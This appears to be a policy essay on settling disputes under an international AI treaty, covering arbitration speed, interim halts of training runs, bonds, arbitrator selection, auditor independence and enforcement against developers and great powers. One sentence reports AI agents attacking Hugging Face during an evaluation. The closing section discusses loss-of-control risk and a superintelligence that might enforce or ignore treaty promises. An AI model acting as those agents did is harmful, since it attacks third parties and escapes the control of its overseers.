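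The Iran nuclear deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), set separate fixed timetables for inspections and penalties. Inspectors would reach the site by day 24. By day 35, A could stop keeping its promises, which in an AI treaty might mean starting a prohibited run itself. According to *A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* (Hickey, 2020), sanctions could return after 65 days. They would not apply retroactively to contracts consistent with the deal, so under a similar rule B's developer could spend those 65 days ordering more chips.

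In practice, the 65 days became more than five years. Curtis and Lincy (2020), in *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism*, explain that the participants could extend the early stages by consensus. Britain, France and Germany began the procedure on 14 January 2020, and ten days later the EU's foreign policy chief extended the first stage. He then said he would "continuously postpone" it to preserve the deal. The three countries themselves wanted the delay, partly because they feared that the United States would use the Security Council to restore the sanctions.

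According to EEAS's *Iran* (2025), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, only the final stage, which the participants could not extend among themselves, kept to its 30 days. An AI treaty could allow extensions only while the disputed training run is paused, so that prolonging the talks would not allow more training.

A full arbitration would be much too slow. Kappos, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Why arbitration may be best route to resolve global AI IP disputes*, report median durations of 11.7 to 22 months at leading arbitration centres. They recommend arbitration, so they had no reason to exaggerate the delay. The commercial court cases they compared took a median of 987 days to reach trial.

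At the World Trade Organization, consultations would normally take up the first 60 days. The panel would then take about 14 months, if it took as long as a typical panel. The WTO's *Resolving disputes* (2015) gives that figure and calls the system "one of the fastest in the world". The WTO's figures for 2022 include panels formed in January that were still working at the end of December. In urgent cases, such as disputes over perishable goods, A could ask for a panel after 20 days and the panel would aim to report within three months, but the run would be over by then even if the panel met that target.

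| Procedure | Decision | Day | Share of the run finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | B's explanation is due | 5 | 6% |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Inspectors enter, if the council approves at once | 6 | 7% |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Council finds a breach | No deadline | Unknown |
| Iran deal | Inspectors enter | 24 | 27% |
| Iran deal | A may stop keeping its own promises | 35 | 39% |
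| Iran deal | Sanctions return, if nobody extends a stage | 65 | 72% |
| Full arbitration | Award | About 355 to 670 | 100%, for 9 to 19 months |
| WTO panel | Report, after 60 days of consultations | About 485 | 100%, for 13 months |

Every day A takes to notice the run delays all of these decisions. If A took 30 days, inspectors under MIRI's draft would arrive with 40% of the training done, and sanctions under the Iran timetable would return five days after the run ended.

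### Capability growth during a case

Suppose the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months. It then grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in *t* months, or eightfold during a 12-month arbitration. If the best models could do two-hour tasks when A complained, they could do 16-hour tasks by the time the award arrived. The factor would be about 16 for the WTO case and 45 for a 22-month arbitration, but less than 1.5 for the Iran deal's 65 days.

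An award that took 12 months would probably come after B's developer had moved on to a newer model, and the developer might have used the disputed model to help build the newer one. An order to delete the disputed model would then remove only part of what the developer had gained from the breach.

The factor of eight describes the newest models, so it doesn't mean that the disputed model has become eight times as capable, let alone eight times as dangerous. A finished model stays the same unless someone trains it further, although better software around it can improve its results. The factor also depends on progress continuing at its usual speed, and a successful treaty would slow it.

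A late ruling still has some value. If the tribunal decides that computing power used to generate training data counts towards the limit, that interpretation will apply to the next run too. The limit may matter more by then, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations. A developer also has less reason to commit a breach if it expects to pay for it eventually. But A needs a temporary order to affect the run that is under way.

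### Emergency arbitrators

Arbitration centres can appoint emergency arbitrators for cases that cannot wait for a full tribunal. Under the Singapore International Arbitration Centre's current rules, SIAC (2025), its president must seek to appoint one within 24 hours of receiving the application and the fee. The emergency arbitrator then has 14 days to make an order, unless the centre extends the time. In A's case the order would come by about day 15, with 17% of the run finished.

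An even faster option has existed since January 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *SIAC Rules 2025* explains that a party can ask for a "protective preliminary order" without telling the other side, and the arbitrator must decide within 24 hours of being appointed. A could therefore have an order by day 2. Asking without notice would be most useful for protecting evidence, because the developer would already be under an order to keep its logs when it learned of the complaint.

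The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *SIAC Rules 2025* describes the safeguards. The applicant must notify the other side within 12 hours, or the order lapses after three days. Even with notice, the order expires after 14 days. The other side must get a chance to present its case as soon as practicable.

A could use these rules only if B's developer had agreed to them, for example as a condition of its licence. Even then, an order issued quickly can take months to enforce. In October 2020 Amazon asked a SIAC emergency arbitrator to stop the Indian retailer Future from selling its shops to a competitor, Reliance. The arbitrator issued the order within about three weeks, but Future disputed its legal force, and India's Supreme Court did not confirm that it was enforceable until August 2021. By February 2022 Future was deep in debt and Reliance had begun taking over its shops anyway. A developer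 could complete three 90-day training runs in the nine months between the order and the Supreme Court's decision.

### The panels at the Olympic Games

The Court of Arbitration for Sport has sent a special division to the Olympic Games since 1996. Its panels aim to rule within 24 hours of an application, though the division's president can extend the deadline. They can work this fast because athletes have accepted the court's authority before the Games begin and the arbitrators are already on call. The president also chooses the panel, so nobody can delay the case by refusing to appoint an arbitrator.

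Copying this for AI would require arbitrators with security clearance, technical advisers and a secure way to receive evidence, all in place before A complains. Keeping these ready would cost money even in years without a dispute, although probably very little compared with the cost of a large training run.

The Olympic panels also show how a quick decision can leave the main question open. In February 2022, a panel had to decide within days whether Kamila Valieva, a 15-year-old Russian figure skater, could compete in Beijing despite a positive drug test. It let her skate without deciding whether she had broken the rules. Nearly two years later, after a full hearing, the court disqualified her, and skating officials changed the results. Officials can reassign a medal two years late, but a finished AI model may have been copied many times by then. A panel that is unsure in an AI dispute should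 therefore be more willing to order a pause.

### Interim measures and a halt in training

International courts can also make temporary orders. The International Court of Justice will generally do so if the state that asks for one meets four conditions:

1. The Court appears, at first sight, to have jurisdiction over the case.
2. The right that the state wants to protect is at least plausible.
3. The order it requests is linked to that right.
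4. There is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to the right before the final judgment.

The first three should be fairly easy for A to meet, as long as the treaty accepts the Court's jurisdiction and sets a clear limit. A would not have to prove the breach yet, but it would need some evidence, such as power records, that the run exists. Halting the run is obviously linked to A's right to have B respect the limit.

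The parties would mainly dispute the fourth condition. In the pulp mills case, Argentina asked the Court in 2006 to suspend construction. The Court refused by 14 votes to 1, because Argentina had not shown that construction posed an imminent threat of irreparable damage to the river. It added that Uruguay was building at its own risk and might later have to undo the work. B could argue that a training run is similar, since an unfinished model harms nobody and the developer can delete it if B loses.

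A has a good answer, which is that inspectors can see whether a mill has been dismantled but may never be sure that every copy of a model has been deleted. A model can also do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The risk is therefore imminent well before day 90, although a court that followed the pulp mills decision closely might let the training continue and prohibit only copying and release.

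If B says that there is no run, an order against training above the limit should not disrupt anything it is doing. B could reasonably object to an order that shut down the whole data centre, which might also serve hospitals or banks. The court should therefore start by prohibiting the disputed run and letting inspectors check. It should order a wider shutdown only if B keeps the inspectors out.

The Court's speed varies. It refused Argentina's request after 70 days, which would be 78% of the way through A's case. In 2022 it took 18 days to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. In 1999 it took about a day to order the United States to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. Arizona executed him anyway, and in 2001 the Court confirmed that its interim orders are legally binding.

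### Two possible errors

The court could stop a lawful run or let a dangerous one finish. Let *p* be the probability that the run is both above the limit and dangerous, *D* the damage that a halt would prevent, and *C* the cost of halting a lawful run. A halt has the lower expected cost when

p × D > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + D).

Suppose each chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent. A 21-day halt would then waste about $25 million in computing time. The developer could resume from its last saved copy, so it would lose time but little completed training. If the delay cost it another $25 million in sales, *C* would be $50 million. If the halt would prevent $1 billion in damage, it would be justified whenever *p* was above about 5%.

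This calculation makes it too easy to stop a run. If *D* includes a small chance of human extinction, almost any accusation will pass the test. A could then accuse B's developer every month and give its own companies a lead. A court should therefore require some independent evidence of the run, such as chip shipments or a witness, however large the possible damage. It should also refuse a second request based on the same facts.

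### A bond for the developer

A compensation bond would make careless accusations more expensive. A deposits money with the court before the halt begins. If the final ruling is that the run was lawful, the developer receives compensation from the bond; otherwise, A gets the money back. Courts in many countries already require such a promise or deposit before granting an injunction, and commercial arbitrators can often do the same.

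For a 21-day halt, the bond might cover the $25 million in computing time plus a fixed daily amount for the delay. Setting that amount in advance would avoid a second long dispute over how much the developer might have earned. The fixed amount would probably undercompensate a developer that lost its lead to a competitor, but a claim for all its lost profits could be so large that no state would dare to ask for a halt.

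The bond also has to work for both poor and rich states. A poor state might have good evidence but not $25 million, so the treaty's members could contribute to a common fund that pays for honest mistakes. A rich state might willingly pay $25 million to delay a rival by three weeks, so its bond should increase after each failed request. A state that knowingly makes a false accusation should temporarily lose the right to request halts.

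If a coastal state detains a foreign ship for illegal fishing, the ship's home state can ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to release it in return for a bond. In its first such case, in 1997, the Tribunal ruled in three weeks. A bond works here because it can usually cover any fine the coastal state later imposes. An AI developer should not be able to continue a disputed training run by paying a deposit, because no realistic sum would cover a disaster.

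### Does speed sacrifice fairness and accuracy?

Fast procedures lead to mistakes that slower ones might avoid. At the Paris Olympics in 2024, a panel of the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled that the coach of the American gymnast Jordan Chiles had challenged her score four seconds too late, and Chiles lost her bronze medal. American officials complained that the court had sent early notices to the wrong email addresses and left them little time to prepare. They then produced video that they said showed the challenge was in time. The court replied that its rules did not allow it to reopen the case, even for conclusive new evidence, so Chiles had to appeal to Switzerland's supreme court.

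Speeding up the final ruling can also exclude the most important evidence. Mealey's International Arbitration Report (2025) describes a new streamlined procedure at SIAC, which aims for an award within three months and normally involves no document production or witnesses. That may be fair for a small unpaid bill. In A's case, it would exclude the logs and engineers' testimony that could show how much computing the run had used, and the award would still arrive too late.

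The better solution is to make only the temporary decision quickly, and to let the full tribunal correct it. Both states would also have to do the slow preparatory work before any dispute. In the Bangladesh Accord cases, the unions waited fourteen months just to learn that the tribunal could hear their claims. With a standing panel and an agreed testing protocol, A's case could go as follows:

- **Day 1:** Three arbitrators on call order B to preserve the logs and every saved copy of the model.
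- **Day 3:** Inspectors enter the site and begin measuring how much computing the run has used.
- **Day 7:** The arbitrators hear both sides and decide whether to pause the run, which is 8% finished. A deposits the bond.
- **Day 28:** The pause ends unless the full tribunal, which now has the inspectors' report, extends it.
- **Month 6:** The full tribunal gives its final ruling, after both sides have questioned the experts, and decides who receives the bond.

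If B refuses to let the inspectors in, the arbitrators could order the pause on day 3 and keep it in force until B agrees to the inspection. If A is wrong and B cooperates, the developer loses three weeks and receives compensation.

This timetable suits a dispute over a limit on computing power, which inspectors can check fairly quickly if the records are genuine. It would work less well for a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. Even the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes weeks to a few months, so inspectors could tell the tribunal little by day 28. The arbitrators could instead let the training continue but prohibit the model's release until the tests are complete, provided the developer can keep the model secure in the meantime.

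## Will the parties trust the body and obey it?

If three arbitrators can pause a training run within a week, both states will want to know who picked them and who pays them. A state or developer that distrusts the arbitrators can use that distrust as an excuse to ignore their rulings. Even a party that thinks a ruling is fair may refuse to obey it if it would lose too much by complying.

### Choosing and paying the decision-makers

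When each side appoints one member of a tribunal, it can count on someone to take its arguments seriously and make sure the other members understand them. But an arbitrator who hopes for more appointments has a reason to favor the side that appointed them. In 2010 the Dutch arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg looked at about 150 decisions in investment cases and found 34 dissents, nearly all by the arbitrator whom the losing side had appointed. The hope of future appointments could explain this, but so could the parties' practice of looking for arbitrators whose published opinions already suit them. Either way, the presiding member often has the deciding vote, so the choice of that person matters most.

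The problem could be worse in disputes over AI developers' promises. A few developers would appear in case after case, while a campaign group might bring one claim in ten years. An arbitrator who wanted regular work would do better to please the developers.

An institution can reduce this risk by making both sides choose from a closed list. That keeps out the most partisan candidates but gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list. Standing judges have salaries and fixed terms, so they don't rely on the parties for their next case. However, Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found strong evidence in 2005 that judges of the International Court of Justice favour their own states. Governments can also stop filling the seats, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization.

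A mixture might suit AI disputes best. Each side would name one member, and the administering body would draw the presiding member by lot from perhaps 30 people whom both sides had approved before any dispute arose. Those 30 would serve a single long term, so they would not have to please anyone to stay on the list.

Arbitrators who charge by the hour earn more from a long case, and a party can obstruct a case by refusing to pay its share of the costs. Russia did this in a dispute with the Netherlands over a Greenpeace ship, the Arctic Sunrise. The Netherlands had to pay Russia's €625,000 share of the deposits, which the tribunal later added to the amount Russia owed.

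Under the model clause for safety frameworks, the developer pays the tribunal's fees. The arbitrators can still be impartial if the developer pays a fixed sum in advance to the administering body and the outcome doesn't affect their pay. A levy on all licensed developers would be safer, because no single company could hold up a case by withholding payment.

### Two challenges to the sports court

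The Court of Arbitration for Sport requires parties to choose their arbitrators from a closed list drawn up by its governing council. Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, challenged the court's independence after the International Skating Union banned her for two years in 2009 over abnormal blood values. The court upheld the ban after a private hearing, although she had asked for a public one. At the time, sports bodies appointed 12 of the council's 20 members, and those 12 had a say in choosing the rest.

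In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights decided that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely consented to arbitration. MediaWrites' *ECHR releases its judgment in the Pechstein case* explains that the International Skating Union is the only worldwide governing body for professional speed skating, so she had to accept its arbitration clause or stop earning her living from the sport. The arbitration therefore had to meet the standards of a fair trial.

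Pechstein lost on independence. The judges accepted that sports organisations had real influence over the list of arbitrators, but did not think this alone made the arbitrators dependent. Two of the seven judges disagreed (Sports Integrity Initiative, 2018). She won on the private hearing, which violated her right to a fair trial (European Court of Human Rights, *The procedures followed by the Court of Arbitration for Sport*, 2018).

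The sports court then changed its rules. The Council of Europe's *Public hearings allowed in disciplinary proceedings* explains that an athlete can now obtain a public hearing in a disciplinary or ethics case without the other side's agreement. The court held one in November 2019 in the World Anti-Doping Agency's case against the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang. The panel banned him for eight years, but Switzerland's supreme court annulled the ban in December 2020 because the presiding arbitrator had posted tweets about Chinese people that cast doubt on his impartiality. A new panel imposed a shorter ban. Anyone choosing arbitrators for a dispute with a Chinese AI developer should therefore check their public statements as carefully as their shareholdings.

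The EU's Court of Justice went further in a football case. In 2015 the Belgian club RFC Seraing sold part of the economic rights in some of its players to a Maltese company, Doyen Sports. FIFA, football's world governing body, prohibits such deals, so it fined the club and barred it from registering new players for several periods. The sports court and then the Swiss supreme court upheld the penalties, and the Belgian courts said they could not re-examine a final award.

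The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-600/23* (2025) explains why that was wrong. FIFA had imposed arbitration on the club, so courts in EU countries must be able to examine in depth whether the award complies with EU public policy, which includes competition law and free movement. They must also be able to grant temporary relief, award damages and end the unlawful conduct. If a national law or a sports association's rule prevents this, the court must disregard it. EAPIL's *Foreign Arbitral Awards Must Undergo a Second Look in the EU* (2025) notes that the judgment covers sports disputes linked to economic activity in the EU.

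The Court of Justice did not prohibit compulsory arbitration. According to White & Case's *Court of Justice of the European Union delivers ruling*, it accepted that such arbitration can serve a legitimate aim, such as settling disputes uniformly. But critics worry about the ruling's effect on arbitration in general. Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* warns that it encourages courts to interfere outside the usual proceedings to annul or enforce an award.

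These judgments would matter for AI if a government made arbitration a condition of selling a model. A developer that had to accept the arbitrators or leave the European market would have about as much choice as Pechstein had. It could argue that it had a right to a public hearing and to full review by an EU court, although neither judgment settles this for AI. Such review would make the system fairer, but it would also give a losing developer another way to delay.

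### Do developers hire their own referees?

Several US proposals would have developers choose the auditors whose reports a tribunal would often rely on. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed "independent verification organizations". These would audit how a developer manages risk and report to federal officials. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five such organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it from liability.

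AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier known to be strict could lose customers to a more lenient one. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a financial reason to inspect the developer carefully and charge more for dangerous practices.

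Insurers may not be able to do this yet. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still mostly priced the risk without reducing it. Insurers also have little reason to worry about the worst accidents in particular, because a policy that pays out at most $1 billion costs them the same whether the accident causes $1 billion or $1 trillion in damage.

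The best reply from supporters of licensed verifiers is that the government would keep control of the standards. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, describes a system in which the government sets the required safety outcomes and expert organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom compares this to an independent crash test. The verifier would test the product itself, so a developer could not pass just by keeping weak promises. The government could also revoke the licence of a verifier that approved dangerous models.

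Supporters often point to other industries. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) notes that Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural problem was ready to fly. But aviation also shows that a company can do most of the checking even when an outside regulator is formally in charge. American regulators had delegated much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

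An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a way to keep private auditors without this conflict of interest. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some measurements. In the second year, it also paid auditors more for accuracy. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, and measuring smoke is much easier than testing an AI model. But it is good evidence that the problem is who chooses and pays the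 auditors, rather than the use of private auditors.

An American regulator could do the same for AI by assigning licensed verifiers to developers and paying the verifiers from a levy. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* also argues that companies should not fund their own audits. Random assignment would be less effective with only five verifiers, as in Connecticut, because each would know it would soon deal with the same developers again.

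Some advocates of auditing have interests of their own. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the four assurance levels, founded the audit institute AVERI. Its funders include Fathom and an AI insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). AVERI does not plan to perform audits and so would not earn fees from them, but an insurer might well gain from rules that require audits or insurance.

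### People outside the case

In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*, the tobacco company and the government were the only parties, but the arbitrators also accepted written submissions from the World Health Organization and its regional body for the Americas. Since 2014, the UN trade law commission's transparency rules for investor-state cases have made such submissions a normal part of the procedure. The rules also require open hearings and published documents, with exceptions for confidential information. An AI tribunal could adopt them with few changes.

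A person who makes a written submission cannot demand documents, question witnesses or appeal. The Aarhus Convention, a mostly European treaty on environmental information and public participation, gives outsiders a stronger role. Any member of the public can complain to its compliance committee that a state has broken the treaty, and environmental groups can nominate candidates for the committee. A similar right under an AI treaty would let a researcher or employee report a breach that every government preferred to ignore. The AI treaty's committee would need to reject weak complaints quickly, since rivals could use them to harass a developer.

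Someone also has to speak for people who don't know they are at risk, like the patients of the hospital with the flawed AI agent. A tribunal could appoint a public advocate with access to the confidential file and the right to question experts. The advocate could object to a settlement that fixed the flaw for only one customer. Appointing an advocate would also cost less than admitting every affected group as a party.

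The ruling and its reasons should be public even if much of the evidence is not. Outsiders can then check whether the tribunal treats American and Chinese developers alike. Publication may make it harder for a government to comply without looking weak. The tribunal could therefore give the loser perhaps two weeks to correct the breach confidentially before it publishes the ruling. It should not wait if people need an immediate warning.

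### Two states that stayed away

Fair procedures do not guarantee that parties will obey. In January 2013 the Philippines began a case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which makes arbitration compulsory for many disputes. China refused to take part, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* records. The case still went ahead. The American Society of International Law explains that under the Convention a tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction, and that a party's absence does not bar the proceedings.

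The Philippines named one of the five arbitrators. China named none, so the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appointed the other four. The president was Japanese, and Chinese officials later cited his nationality as a sign of bias. The Convention's rule on default appointments let the case proceed but gave China an argument against the result. An AI treaty would have a similar problem if one official filled all the empty seats, which is another reason to draw names from a list approved in advance.

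In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within the "nine-dash line", which covers most of the South China Sea. China's foreign ministry declared the award "null and void" (Daily Sabah, 2016), and China kept the military bases it had built on artificial islands. The tribunal had also found that China unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal. China let them return after a new Philippine president visited Beijing that October, but without acknowledging the award. Its ships have since obstructed them again. The fishermen's temporary access seems to have depended more on good relations than on the ruling.

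Russia was less consistent. In September 2013 its forces boarded the Arctic Sunrise after a Greenpeace protest at an offshore oil platform and detained the 30 people on board. The Netherlands, where the ship was registered, began arbitration. It also obtained an interim order from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea requiring Russia to release the ship and crew in return for a €3.6 million bond. Russia ignored the order, but freed the crew under an amnesty a few weeks later and the ship in 2014.

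Russia did not take part in the Arctic Sunrise arbitration either. Raam op Rusland's *Russian-Dutch settlement on Arctic Sunrise is a recognition of international law* lists three awards: one in 2014 on the tribunal's jurisdiction, one in 2015 finding the arrests unlawful, and one in 2017 ordering Russia to pay €5.4 million. Russia did not recognise these findings, according to The Moscow Times (2019), but in May 2019 the Russian and Dutch governments announced a full and final settlement.

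UiT's *Settlement of the Dispute Concerning the Arctic Sunrise* (2019) cites press reports that Russia would pay the Netherlands at least €2.7 million, half the award. The terms are confidential. Russia agreed to pay almost two years after the compensation award, but in the joint statement it did not accept the outcome of the arbitration. By contrast, it is not known to have paid any of the roughly $50 billion that another tribunal awarded in 2014 to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. The small sum and a statement that let Russia save face probably made the Dutch case easier to settle, though neither government has fully explained its reasons.

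### How Iran's own money paid the awards

Iran and the United States found a more dependable way to pay awards when their relations were extremely hostile. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days. President Carter froze Iranian assets, and American companies filed hundreds of lawsuits over contracts and property they had lost in the revolution.

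Iran agreed to negotiate over the American hostages only in the autumn of 1980, through Algeria. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Algeria was apt choice as intermediary on hostages* described Algeria as opposed to the American-brokered peace between Egypt and Israel but uninvolved in the war between Iran and Iraq. Algeria's negotiators also let it be known that they had no sympathy for Iran's December demand for a $24 billion deposit, which included $10 billion for the former Shah's wealth. Neither Iran nor the United States could easily dismiss Algeria as the other side's friend. It would be much harder to say the same of the Hong Kong mediation body in a dispute between the United States and China.

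The American and Iranian governments never negotiated directly. In ADST's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022), an oral history, the State Department lawyer Mark Feldman recalls that he and a colleague drafted 25 pages on how to settle the claims. The Algerian intermediaries thought the Iranians would not cope with even eight pages of legal language, so the final text was about three and a half. The Americans proposed The Hague and the UNCITRAL Rules because they thought Iran was most likely to accept these. Those rules allow a majority of the arbitrators to make awards, so the tribunal could work even if the Iranians never attended.

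The result was the Algiers Accords of January 1981. The Government of Algeria's *General Declaration* (1981) records commitments that Iran and the United States each made to Algeria, so the two countries did not have to sign a joint document. Iran freed the hostages, the United States released Iranian assets, and claims against Iran moved from American courts to a new tribunal in The Hague. The former hostages had to give up their own claims.

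Iran and the United States each appoint three of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal's nine members. Those six choose the other three, or an outside authority does if they cannot agree. In 1984 two Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish colleague. Iran replaced them and the tribunal resumed its work. It has resolved almost all of about 4,700 private American claims and awarded more than $2.5 billion, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal*.

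Iran could not avoid paying these awards by refusing to cooperate, because a bank in the Netherlands already held its money. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) sets out how this worked:

1. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into escrow when the Accords were signed.
2. In August 1981 it transferred another $2.038 billion to the Dutch bank, which put $1 billion of this into a Security Account and sent the rest to Iran.
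3. The bank paid awards against Iran from the Security Account.
4. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to restore it to that level.
5. Iran would get back whatever remained after the last award.

The fourth step eventually failed. Iran topped up the account for many years but stopped after several large awards reduced it to $253.6 million in November 1992. It argued that the remaining private claims came to no more than $62 million before interest, so it had no reason to keep $500 million in the account. In 2000 the tribunal rejected this argument as contrary to the plain text, but did not order a payment because it expected Iran to comply.

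Iran did not comply, and the United States returned to the tribunal. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal formally asked Iran to pay but acknowledged that it could not enforce its decisions. It refused to suspend Iran's claims against the United States pending payment, because its mandate was to decide claims. Iran answered the American complaint by saying that it had paid every award, and the tribunal did not contradict this. Iran was in breach, but this doesn't appear to have cost any claimant money.

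In 1990 Iran agreed to pay a lump sum to settle American claims of under $250,000. A US commission examined 3,066 of them and upheld 1,066, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs*. The successful claimants received their full principal, about $41.6 million in total, and roughly 35% of the interest.

Iran also stood to gain from the tribunal because it had filed large claims of its own, many over military equipment that the Shah had paid for and the United States had not delivered. In 2016 the United States settled one such claim by returning $400 million and paying $1.3 billion in interest. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016) notes that critics saw the payment as a ransom, because Iran released American prisoners at about the same time.

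### Why losing states comply

| Case | Money already held | Benefit from cooperating | Security stakes | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, awards to Americans | $1 billion at the start | Release of assets; its own claims | Low | The bank paid the awards |
| Iran, duty to top up the account | None beyond the existing balance | Its own claims, which continued anyway | Low | Stopped paying in 1992 |
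| Russia, Arctic Sunrise | None | Better relations with the Netherlands | Fairly low | Paid about half |
| China, South China Sea | None | Little that depended on the award | High | Rejected the award |

Four cases cannot prove a general rule, and these countries differ in many ways. The two Iranian rows are the most informative comparison because they share the same state, tribunal and account. Iran let the bank pay awards from money Iran no longer controlled, but broke its promise to add more to the account. By then most of the large claims were over, and breaking the promise did not stop Iran's own claims.

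Security interests seem to outweigh the other reasons for complying. China would have had to give up a claim to most of a strategically important sea, and no likely penalty was as serious as that loss. Russia only had to pay a fairly small amount of money.

The effect of reputation is harder to assess. Concern for reputation may help explain why Russia settled and why China tried to discredit the tribunal instead of just ignoring it, but it did not make China obey. A developer that needs customers and investors has more to lose from a public finding that it broke its word, at least if its customers can switch to a competitor.

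### Leverage over a developer

A deposit is the simplest way to apply the Iranian example to AI. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, and the disputed model brings in a fifth of it, or about $77 million a week. A deposit of $500 million would equal about six and a half weeks of the model's sales. The developer might gladly lose that much to keep selling the model for a year. The tribunal should therefore be able to draw on the deposit every week until the developer complies, and the developer should have to refill it.

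Failing to refill the account needs its own penalty, because refilling was the promise Iran broke. A government could make the developer's licence lapse automatically if the balance stayed below a minimum for ten days, so that nobody would need to win a second case.

A licence is the strongest way to make a developer comply, as long as the developer needs the licensing country's market, because it cannot earn money there without continuing permission. A government could require a licence to sell an advanced model or to run a large data centre. The weakness of a licence is political. The developer's home government may not want to stop one of its most valuable companies, and a foreign government can usually close only its own market.

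Insurance can also help enforce rulings. If an insurer could cancel a developer's cover for ignoring a ruling, business customers that required insurance would have to stop using the developer's model. This only works if the law or the customers require cover. A developer with enough cash might also prefer to pay for accidents itself, unless the law forbids it.

Controlling access to chips would hurt most developers, because each new generation of models has so far needed more computing power. But withholding future chips would not affect those already in a data centre, so it could not stop a training run in progress. A company could also buy or rent chips under another name where other channels exist. The New York Convention already helps the winner of an arbitration reach a private developer's assets in many countries, so chip controls would be most useful against a company that had moved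 its money and equipment out of reach.

### What would bind a great power?

These levers are much weaker against the United States or China. A deposit of $10 billion would be about 0.03% of a year's American output. Even a much larger sum might not be enough. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, and Russia continued its war in Ukraine. The freeze also gave China a strong reason not to leave large sums where rivals could seize them. Deposits could still cover penalties for small breaches, such as a late incident report, and could compensate a developer after a mistaken halt.

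No outside body can grant or withdraw a great power's licence to act, and its government controls its companies' licences. Insurance has even less effect, because a large state can pay its own losses.

Chips give more leverage, mainly over China. Chinese developers still want advanced American chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, so a tribunal could take away only what China still receives. Promising better access in return for compliance might work better than threatening to reduce it, if China believed the United States would keep its promise.

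The same lever would be weak against the United States. Nvidia is American, and the countries that supply its most important manufacturing equipment and chips depend heavily on American military protection. China has its own lever, which it used in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons require. An AI treaty could let a tribunal authorise the winner of a case to withhold such goods from the loser. That would be fairer than a penalty that only China had to fear, although both governments would start looking for other suppliers as soon as they signed.

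The most promising way to get both sides to comply is to make each side's restraint depend on the other's. If China values the American limit on training, it has a reason to obey a ruling that keeps that limit in force, and the United States has the same reason if it values China's limit. The tribunal would decide when one side could suspend some of its obligations and when it had to resume them. The first obligations suspended should be minor ones, such as sharing research, rather than the training limit. This arrangement can still collapse in a crisis, as the Indus Waters Treaty did when India suspended it after the attack in Kashmir.

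Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, argues that the punishment for breaking an AI agreement should exceed the violator's gain. The World Trade Organization limits retaliation to the harm done, but a state expecting a decisive advantage from superintelligence might accept a penalty of that size. Manheim suggests that the future AI system itself could enforce the agreement. He argues that if governments agreed widely enough that treachery was unacceptable, a superintelligence with roughly human values would learn this and refuse to reward the state that had cheated to build it. A superintelligence without such values would be too dangerous to build anyway.

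Manheim acknowledges that this would not be enough by itself and might change the incentives only slightly. He also concedes that developers might build a system that served them and ignored their earlier promises, but he considers that self-defeating because nobody could trust such a system. But a government willing to break the treaty would probably believe it could build a system that obeyed it, so the prospect of being punished by its own system would not deter it.
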